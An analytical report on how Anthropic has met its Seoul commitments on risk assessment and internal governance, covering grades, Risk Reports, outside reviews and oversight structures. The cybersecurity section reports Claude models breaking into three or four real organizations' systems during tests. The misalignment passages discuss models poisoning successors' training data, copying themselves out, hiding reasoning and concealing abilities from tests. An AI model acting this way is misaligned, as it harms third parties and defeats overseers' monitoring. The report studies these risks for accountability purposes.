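# Anthropic's Record on Its Seoul Commitments to Invest in Risk Assessment and Internal Governance

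## What Anthropic promised and how the Seoul Tracker graded it

Anthropic, the San Francisco AI company that develops the Claude models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with fifteen other companies in May 2024, at the time of the AI Seoul Summit. The commitments are eight voluntary promises to the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea. Two of them concern the company more than its models. In Commitment V, the signatories promised to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk. In Commitment VI, they promised to adhere to the earlier commitments and to support this with internal governance, assigned roles and enough resources. In February 2025, when the companies' safety frameworks were due, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, published the Seoul Tracker, a report card on all sixteen companies. Anthropic got a B-, and no company got a higher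 grade.

### What the companies signed

The original sixteen companies include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, the French start-up Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the agreement in an online archive of AI policy documents. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts four companies that joined later in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The British government last added names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. The agreement calls the commitments voluntary and has no penalties or inspector.

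The agreement set only one deadline. Each company was to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A British government statement at the close of the Seoul meeting, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, exempted companies that already had a framework. Anthropic was one of them, so the deadline required little new from it, and what it took on in Seoul was mostly open-ended.

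Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic names dangerous abilities in advance, which it calls capability thresholds. It tests its models for these abilities and adds security and deployment safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, an early account of the policy, Anthropic said it would either demonstrate that a model lacked such an ability or act as if the model had it.

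The first four Seoul commitments largely describe one process for managing risk. Companies assess the risks of their most capable models throughout development and use (I). They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable (II), explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds (III), and say what they will do if a model crosses one (IV). In the extreme case, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Commitments V and VI depend on these four and make little sense without them.

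### Turning Commitments V and VI into tests

Commitment V opens with a promise to "continually invest in advancing their ability to implement commitments i-iv". The rest of the paragraph spells out where the effort should go, and yields four questions to put to a company:

1. Does it keep investing in finding and assessing risks?
2. Does it keep working on how it defines its thresholds?
3. Does it have processes for checking that its safeguards still work, and for adding more when they don't?
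4. Does it both contribute to and take account of emerging best practice, international standards and the science of AI risk?

Commitment V does not specify a sum of money, a headcount or a share of revenue, so a company could satisfy a lenient reader with very little. But the word "continually" means that compliance depends on the trend over time. A good set of evaluations in 2024 would not show that a company was still meeting the commitment in 2026, when the models are far more capable and the old tests may no longer be informative.

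Commitment VI is shorter and covers more ground:

1. Does the company in fact adhere to Commitments I to V?
2. Has it developed internal accountability and governance frameworks, and does it review them continuously?
3. Has it assigned roles and responsibilities?
4. Has it given those people sufficient resources?

In Commitment VI, companies promise to adhere to the earlier commitments, "including by" setting up governance, which makes governance one means of adherence. A company would therefore fail Commitment VI if it had governance committees but ignored its own thresholds, or if it behaved well but had put nobody in charge of ensuring that it did. The commitment doesn't define "sufficient" resources, so each company judges its own budget unless outsiders have enough information to dispute its judgment.

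Commitment VII requires public transparency about how a company carries out the first six commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Under that exception, Anthropic could probably keep a detailed safety budget private without breaching the commitment, but this would leave the question about resources unanswered.

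A clause in the preamble complicates all eight tests. It says that because the science is still developing, the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" may change, as long as they announce the change publicly and give their reasons. On a narrow reading, a company can replace one method with another, such as an old kind of evaluation with a new one, but must still do everything in the eight paragraphs. On a broad reading, the paragraphs themselves can change, and only the three general outcomes above them stay fixed: that companies manage risk effectively, are accountable, and are appropriately transparent. A company could then drop a specific promise, explain why, and still have kept to the agreement. The narrow reading seems better, since a pledge means little if the company that made it can cancel it by publishing an explanation, but the wording supports both. The difference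 matters for Anthropic because it rewrote the RSP in February 2026.

### The Seoul Tracker

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early reaction on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that the companies had in effect promised to write responsible scaling policies, and that this was about as good as such a promise could be. It also complained that almost nobody paid attention to what the existing policies said or whether companies were following them. The Seoul Tracker was an attempt to examine both.

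Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, created the Seoul Tracker and launched it with a short post on the forum LessWrong on the first day of the Paris summit. Each company received a letter grade, which Johnston described as "one opinionated take" on the quality of its commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. He also advised readers not to take the grades "too seriously."

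On the day the frameworks fell due, there was little implementation to assess, and several of the documents were new, so grades from that week mostly reflect what the documents said. The Midas Project summarized the companies' promises as "red line" policies for evaluating risk, which fairly describes Commitments I to IV but leaves out most of V and VI.

Six of the sixteen companies the tracker graded got an F. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, did not publicly fulfil all components of the commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, says that by the tracker's count four companies had complied in part and six had fallen short. That leaves six that had fully met the commitments. Anthropic was presumably among them because it had the top grade, though neither the Midas Project's announcement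 nor the ITU's summary lists the six.

If so, full marks for compliance came with a B- at best for quality. This can happen because a company can publish a document that touches on everything in the agreement but commits it to little. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, and Johnston complained that the policies differed mostly "in how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks". It did credit OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing dangers that safety researchers take seriously: biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not.

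Neither the announcement nor Johnston's post has separate marks for Commitments V and VI. The B- is for Anthropic's framework as a whole, so it isn't a grade for investment or governance alone.

Johnston planned to update the tracker as companies released or changed their policies, but it is unclear whether he ever revised Anthropic's grade. The published figures all describe the situation in February 2025, when the October 2024 version of the RSP was in force.

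Johnston's opinion of the policy later changed. A few months on, after Anthropic had revised the RSP and activated a stricter tier of safeguards called ASL-3, he discussed the new thresholds for AI research and development in comments on LessWrong. The next threshold, AI R&D-4, covers models that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. As Johnston read the policy, a model that crossed it would need no security or deployment measures beyond the ASL-3 ones already in place. Anthropic would only have to add a written case that the model was not dangerously misaligned. He would have preferred a much lower threshold, the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, which the October 2024 version had used only as a checkpoint. Anthropic would then have had some practice applying its rules before it had to deal with "an endless supply of fully automated remote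 workers". He acknowledged that parts of the policy confused him and that he was commenting as an outsider. But he follows these documents for a living, so if he could not tell which tier a threshold belonged to, that is evidence of unclear drafting.

The Midas Project made the criticism formal in July 2025 with *How Anthropic’s AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark*. It complained that the RSP requires more safeguards only at implausibly high levels of risk, that Anthropic had weakened the policy with last-minute changes, and that its unclear language makes the company hard to hold to account. The Midas Project had given Anthropic a B-, its best grade, five months earlier, but clearly did not regard that as an endorsement.

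Other assessors have reached similar conclusions using different methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit and faults them for being so vague that it is difficult to "determine whether commitments have been kept". Even a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score only 54% on its scale, three times the median.

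The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI risk, published more recent grades in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic again came first, out of nine companies, with a C+, the same overall grade as in the previous winter. Two of the index's headings are close to Commitments V and VI. On risk assessment Anthropic got a C+, level with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On governance and accountability it got a B, a full grade above OpenAI in second place. The institute was not grading the Seoul commitments and used its own indicators, six for risk assessment and four for governance, but the grades suggest that Anthropic stood out for its governance rather than its risk assessment.

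### How Anthropic accounts for its promises

Anthropic describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments in its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages organized by theme. Each entry ends with a list of the pledges it relates to. Anthropic has signed several, including the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and a Seoul AI Business Pledge, which is separate from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Hub does not match entries to the numbered commitments in the Frontier agreement, so the middle column below does this based on the agreement's wording. The last column follows the Hub as of 23 July 2026.

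| Entry in the Transparency Hub | Seoul commitment it bears on | Does Anthropic link it to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework (its document for legal requirements) | I–IV | Yes |
| Risk identification | I, II, V | Yes |
| Internal and external risk assessments | I, V | Yes |
| Information sharing on risks | V, VII | Yes |
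| Public reports on AI systems | VII | Yes |
| Post-deployment monitoring, with whistleblowing channels | V, VI | No |
| Technical standards | V | No |
| Corporate governance and financing | VI | No |
| Cybersecurity safeguards | III | No |

Anthropic thus labels its work on risk assessment as a response to Seoul, but not its work on internal governance. The missing label isn't evidence that the practice is missing, because Anthropic seems to have applied the labels loosely. Commitment III covers "robust security controls for unreleased model weights", and Commitment V covers contributions to international standards, but the entries on cybersecurity and standards also lack the label, even though Anthropic describes a good deal of activity under both.

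A label also doesn't show that a practice happened. The entry on risk assessments lists nine techniques, including regular evaluations, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and tests by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic introduces them as techniques that "we may employ". That phrase was in the November 2024 version of the page and has remained in every revision since. Some entries are more definite. In the one on public reports, Anthropic promises a Risk Report on its models every three to six months.

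In November 2024 Anthropic defined its capability thresholds as abilities that, under its existing safeguards, "would present intolerable levels of risk", which is close to the language of Commitment II. By August 2025 it had replaced this with thresholds that correspond to different levels of security and deployment measures, and the July 2026 version is similar. The newer definition describes what Anthropic will do when a model crosses a threshold, but it no longer states how bad the risk would be if Anthropic did nothing, which Commitment II requires companies to specify.

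The Hub's coverage of governance has grown. The 2024 page had no entry for whistleblowing or corporate governance. The August 2025 page described three ways for employees to raise safety concerns, including an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the RSP, and linked them only to the G7 code. By July 2026, Anthropic had also linked them to the Trusted Tech Alliance, another voluntary pledge, and added an entry on its corporate structure. That entry covers the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic has never cited the anonymous channel as a response to Commitment VI, although it is about as direct a response as a company could give.

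## Checking the promise to keep investing in risk assessment

The most direct evidence that a company keeps investing in risk assessment would be the staff, money and computing power it devotes to the work. Better tests and more access for outside testers would also count. Anthropic publishes a great deal about its tests and a fair amount about outside testing, but very little about the resources behind them. Neither the Transparency Hub nor the RSP includes a budget or headcount for risk assessment.

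The company's overall finances are easier to see. In October 2026 it filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies submit before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion of it, and has committed roughly $800 billion to computing. None of his headline figures is for safety work. A shortage of money is therefore unlikely to explain any weakness in Anthropic's tests. But the totals don't show whether risk assessment has grown as fast as the rest of the company, so evidence of continual investment has to come from the assessments themselves.

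### From capability reports to Risk Reports

Anthropic began modestly in 2024, writing internal Capability Reports on how close its models were to the thresholds and publishing overviews for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 admission that some of the tests for these reports lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without such techniques, tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

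System cards, the documents Anthropic publishes with new models, now cover much more. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic had experts test whether the model could help with biological weapons and ran two uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Anthropic also tested the model's ability to work autonomously and explained how the results changed its latest overall risk assessment.

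A second line of work began in 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage, the risk of a model deliberately undermining its developers, for instance by corrupting safety research. Anthropic gave the full text to METR and to its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). METR also received the internal team's draft review, sample data from earlier alignment assessments, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below its autonomy threshold (METR, 2025). This let METR check some of the reasoning against the underlying material.

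When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. The RSP didn't require it, because Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic wrote it anyway because, it said, "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. That was sensible, but it was also an admission that the tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version and found the evidence generally clear.

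Later that month Anthropic introduced Risk Reports. Unlike a system card, which describes one model or family at release, a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models, plus internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and weighs their abilities against the safeguards in place. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to explain in each report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to analyze significantly riskier models between reports. Anthropic had already published a separate analysis of Mythos Preview in April. That analysis, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), examined the model's ability to keep secrets and to reason without showing its reasoning.

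In its first Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about model use, which METR criticized for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

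METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. This is perhaps the best argument for outside review in the record, because an interested party easily overlooks errors of this kind.

METR's work on Anthropic is easier to follow than any other outside body's. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity abilities in 2026. The Transparency Hub also lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but doesn't include what the center examined.

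### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's latest risk report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August, just under six months after RSP 3.0 took effect and near the end of the permitted three to six months. The next is due by mid-February 2027. The report describes the situation as of 15 July, when Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and was using a somewhat stronger system, which it calls Model 2, only internally.

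Anthropic assessed four risks: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. It rated none of them above "low". The misalignment rating rose to "low" from "very low" in February. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's long critical reading of the report, noted that Anthropic's own argument supported "very low" and that the company chose the higher rating because it was less certain.

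Commitment V first requires continued work on finding and assessing risks, and Anthropic has done plenty of it. For misalignment, it considered eight ways a model might cause a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company. It then tested whether models could do such things unnoticed. The models were poor at reasoning without leaving a visible trace and at disguising their actions. These tests have an obvious weakness, which is that a model good at hiding its abilities might hide them from the tests too. Anthropic concedes that its models may have stronger covert abilities and may recognize tests more often than it believes.

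Anthropic was running out of useful tests for automated research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. The remaining measures differed on how much Model 2 had improved. By Mowshowitz's account, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, about a month's progress. But it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

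The report also leaves offensive hacking out of the four dangers it covers, although Anthropic assesses hacking under the Frontier Compliance Framework. Mowshowitz understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough to qualify, but still found the omission odd. The omission looks odder given what happened in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests that year.

Commitment V also asks companies to keep working on their thresholds, and Anthropic revised two of them between February and July. A model now crosses the automated research threshold in either of two ways:

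- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible cause.

Doubling here refers to the overall rate of progress, not to researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This is much clearer than the February wording. The threshold for novel weapons also became clearer, but it is narrower. It now concerns models that can substitute for scarce human experts, and Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic might miss other routes to such weapons.

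The main dispute about the report was whether Anthropic had already crossed the research threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), Anthropic's public text was firmer than its private one. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If Brinsa's account is right, the public version left out the most important doubt, which was whether the speedup already exceeded a factor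 of 2.

METR based its review on a larger investigation, for which Anthropic shared internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models and let METR interview staff. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The access was exceptional, but the public can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely.

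By then Anthropic had told investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thought it already had, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. This matters because the RSP requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model over this threshold and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic decides whether a model is over the threshold, so it largely determines whether it must get an outside review.

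The misalignment section got a lighter check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Neither METR review covers the weapons sections.

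Those sections contain the worst news for the third part of Commitment V, checking that safeguards still work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. After discovering this, Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on its safeguards. It therefore has a process that can find such failures and correct the record, but not a strong one, since it took eleven months to notice the missing filters.

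Anthropic disclosed other lapses in the same report. It had at one point run unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and it had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. Mowshowitz thought slightly better of the company afterward because it didn't have to reveal any of this.

The last part of Commitment V is about contributing to best practice and learning from it. Anthropic is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that develops safety standards, and has advised the US standards agency NIST on its framework for managing AI risk. It also pays outside organizations to develop new evaluations. Publishing METR's criticism is another contribution, since other companies can see which arguments failed. One sign of learning is that Anthropic clarified the research threshold in April after readers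 pointed out that the February wording was ambiguous.

### Goals on the Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is the nearest thing Anthropic has to a public plan for future investment. It sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". In April 2026 the company announced that it had met two:

- It had launched its "moonshot" research projects, which explore unusual ways to protect its systems against the best-resourced attackers.
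- It had finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

These goals were easy to verify and fairly easy to meet, since one required starting something and the other writing something. Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. Its log of policy updates through the end of May lists no other goals as complete. The harder goals would be more informative. Anthropic wants to keep records of every critical activity in its AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. It also wants its own testers to become better at defeating its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which rewards people for finding weaknesses.

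Anthropic grades itself on all of this. It shares the Roadmap with its staff, its board and the Trust, and must report missed goals in its Risk Reports. The RSP also provides for an outside compliance review about once a year, but that review covers procedures, not results. The reviewer might therefore confirm that Anthropic had reported on a security goal without judging whether its systems had become more secure.

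### The cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, which its first search hadn't found because it missed some of the tests with internet access.

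The same outside partner built all four tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal in such tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions.

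In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed more than the configuration error, citing a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards. Anthropic notified the affected organizations, announced changes to its security and alignment practices, and planned an independent review by METR.

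Anthropic also widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This search is probably the clearest public sign of how much computing power Anthropic will devote to checking its models.

But the search came late. US Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that an April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed after replying to Casar, dated from January and went unnoticed for about seven months.

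This also weakens the August Risk Report, which argues in part that a model pursuing a dangerous aim would have to reason about it repeatedly, and that monitoring would catch that reasoning at least once. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had missed real break-ins until another company's disclosure prompted it to look. His objection is a good reason to have less confidence in the argument, though it doesn't refute it, since the argument concerns monitoring of everyday use inside the company.

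### The AI Safety Index on risk assessment

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is an outside judgment of the trend. The institute collects evidence on each company from public documents and a questionnaire, and sorts it into indicators under broad headings. Independent experts give each company a letter grade under each heading, and the institute averages these into an overall grade. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that keeps good work private will tend to score badly.

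Anthropic reportedly got a B for risk assessment in the Winter 2025 edition, so its C+ in Summer 2026 would be a fall of two steps. In the Summer 2025 edition, the institute had singled out Anthropic's risk assessments because it was the only company to have run trials of biological risk with human participants, but two competitors had caught up a year later.

A lower grade doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic was doing less. Its assessments grew longer and more open over this period, and it gave METR more access. But its models improved faster than its ability to measure them, so tests that deserved a B in 2025 could easily deserve a lower grade once the models became too capable for those tests to measure.

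## Checking who is responsible inside the company

Somebody has to decide whether a model is safe enough, even when test results are unclear. In Commitment VI, the companies promised to assign such responsibilities and to give the people who hold them sufficient resources. Anthropic had assigned responsibility before Seoul. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, traces the promise to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer to the first version of the RSP. It is harder to tell whether the officer could block a release that the rest of the company wanted.

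### The officer's duties

Under version 3.4 of the RSP, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic gives the officer six main duties:

- proposing changes to the policy when needed
- approving decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources
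- receiving and dealing with reports of possible breaches
- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy

The second duty gives the post most of its authority. The last is nearly as important, because much of the policy depends on judgment. For example, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those it has already analyzed. If the officer interprets "significantly" to mean a very large increase, the 30-day period may never begin.

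Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its chief technology officer, was the first Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Kaplan apparently still has both jobs, though the evidence is indirect. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists the chief science officer among those who can veto big advances in capability, where the RSP itself lists the Responsible Scaling Officer. The RSP gives only the officer's title, though Anthropic has promised to assign responsibility and could easily add the name.

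### Who approves what

The RSP divides decisions among the chief executive (Dario Amodei), the officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust:

| Decision | Chief executive and officer | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an ordinary Risk Report and the model plans that depend on it | Decide together | Learns afterward | Learns afterward |
| Approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks | Must approve | Must approve | Must approve |
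| Change the RSP | Propose | Approves | Gives advice |
| Choose outside reviewers for a Risk Report | No specific role | Gives advice | Must approve |
| Order an outside review that the RSP doesn't otherwise require | No specific role | No specific role | Can order one |
| Rule that a public Risk Report is significantly redacted | Either can | Can | Can |

For an ordinary Risk Report, Anthropic's experts write a draft and colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for the model can go ahead. They must promptly send the board and the Trust their decision, the report and the internal feedback. Sending the feedback is a good rule because directors can see which objections the two executives overrode, but they see them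 only after the executives have decided.

The rules are stricter when Anthropic argues that its models add little risk because other developers' models are dangerous anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. A stronger check is sensible here, since any company in a race can make the same argument. This requirement presumably didn't apply to the August 2026 report, in which Anthropic rated no risk above "low". Mowshowitz described the board and the Trust as having vetoes over big advances in capability, but the RSP gives them one only when the argument about other developers plays a major role.

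Both the chief executive and the officer must approve a report, so either one should be able to block it. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, or who can appoint or remove the officer. If the chief executive could replace the officer, the officer's veto would be weaker than the text suggests.

Executive approval has already let weak reasoning through at least once. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* faulted the reasoning in the February 2026 Risk Report. If Anthropic followed its procedure, both executives had approved that report after seeing internal criticism of it. The approval step is meant to catch bad arguments, though one failure in a new process isn't damning.

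### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust gets most of its power from electing directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which five voting trustees would elect one of the company's five directors, then two, and eventually three. The trustees also get advance notice of certain important board actions. By October 2026, Anthropic had told investors in its S-1 that the directors the Trust can elect and remove would make up a majority of the board.

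In version 3.2 of the RSP, from April 2026, Anthropic authorized the Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and made regular briefings a formal requirement. The Trust can now get a review even if Anthropic judges that its models are below the automated research threshold. But the review may be private, so the public might never learn its findings, and it is unclear whether the Trust has requested one.

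Critics have long doubted that the Trust could withstand serious opposition. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique from the website AI Lab Watch, said that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The S-1 gives more of them. Just before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic will issue a special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Employees other than the founders will get a separate class of stock with voting rights only on limited matters.

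Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave. If he is right, the concern about an override was justified, although the founders would need employees to agree. Outside investors could not overrule the Trust alone, which is some protection against commercial pressure.

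Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its two appointments in 2026 fit that description fairly well. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Kahn (2026) reported that the Trust added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs in October, and expected the planned share sale to put increasing pressure on the whole structure. Neither man is best known for work on AI safety. Trustees without that background can still ask hard questions, but they will depend more on the company's briefings and on outside reviewers, which makes the April powers more valuable.

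### What happens when an employee reports a breach

Anthropic's policy on noncompliance and retaliation shows how responsibility is supposed to work when something goes wrong. Suppose an engineer discovers that a new model has been doing large-scale, fully autonomous research inside the company for two months. The RSP treats any such model as posing significantly greater risks, so Anthropic should have published an analysis within 30 days, but the engineer can't find one.

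If she isn't sure that this is a breach, she can make an informal inquiry first. This is allowed under the version of the noncompliance policy that Anthropic released internally in February 2026 and published on 24 March. That version also added reporting channels and brought the policy into line with RSP 3.0.

If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can file a formal report under her own name or anonymously. The earlier version of the policy used NAVEX, a commercial reporting service, for anonymous reports, according to an analysis by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. But if only a dozen people know about the model, her managers may be able to guess from the contents of an anonymous report who wrote it.

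She can also choose whether to send the report to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. She would be wise to avoid the officer here, because the officer probably approved the model's use and may have decided that the 30-day rule did not apply.

Anthropic must then investigate promptly, document its findings and, if she is right, take proportionate corrective action. The RSP sets no deadline and doesn't specify who investigates. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company rejects, so management can't keep a complaint from the directors simply by dismissing it. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but it can choose whether to tell the public. If Anthropic concluded in this case that it had only missed a publication deadline, the board would hear about it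 in the next quarterly update. The RSP does not provide for sending these updates to the Trust.

If the engineer's complaint is about the officer personally, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. This keeps the officer from investigating himself, but the RSP doesn't require that director to be independent. The board includes Dario Amodei and its chair, Daniela Amodei, who is also the company's president. Both founded Anthropic with Kaplan. A director elected by the Trust would be a better recipient, and Anthropic could easily write that into the policy.

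In its RSP, Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Non-disparagement clauses forbid people to criticize a company. Anthropic also promises not to use them to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly, or to keep the clauses themselves secret. Ordinary confidentiality duties may still limit what they can reveal.

AIWI noted that the earlier policy covered only suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handled other misconduct, including other violations of law, under policies that were not public at the time. AIWI thought that research partners and evaluation organizations, as well as employees, could probably use the channel. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes separate routes for members of the public, such as a bug bounty program and an email address for safety issues. These are mainly for reporting security flaws and unsafe model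 behavior.

This policy is decent as written, and the March version improved it. But the RSP doesn't require Anthropic to publish how many reports it receives or how many it confirms, so outsiders can't judge whether staff trust the channel enough to use it.

### Whether a co-founder can be an independent check

There is a good argument for giving the job to someone as senior as Kaplan. A chief science officer understands what the models can do and can speak to the chief executive as an equal or near equal. The company could more easily ignore a compliance manager several levels down. Authority matters a great deal if the officer has to stop a release that hundreds of colleagues have worked toward.

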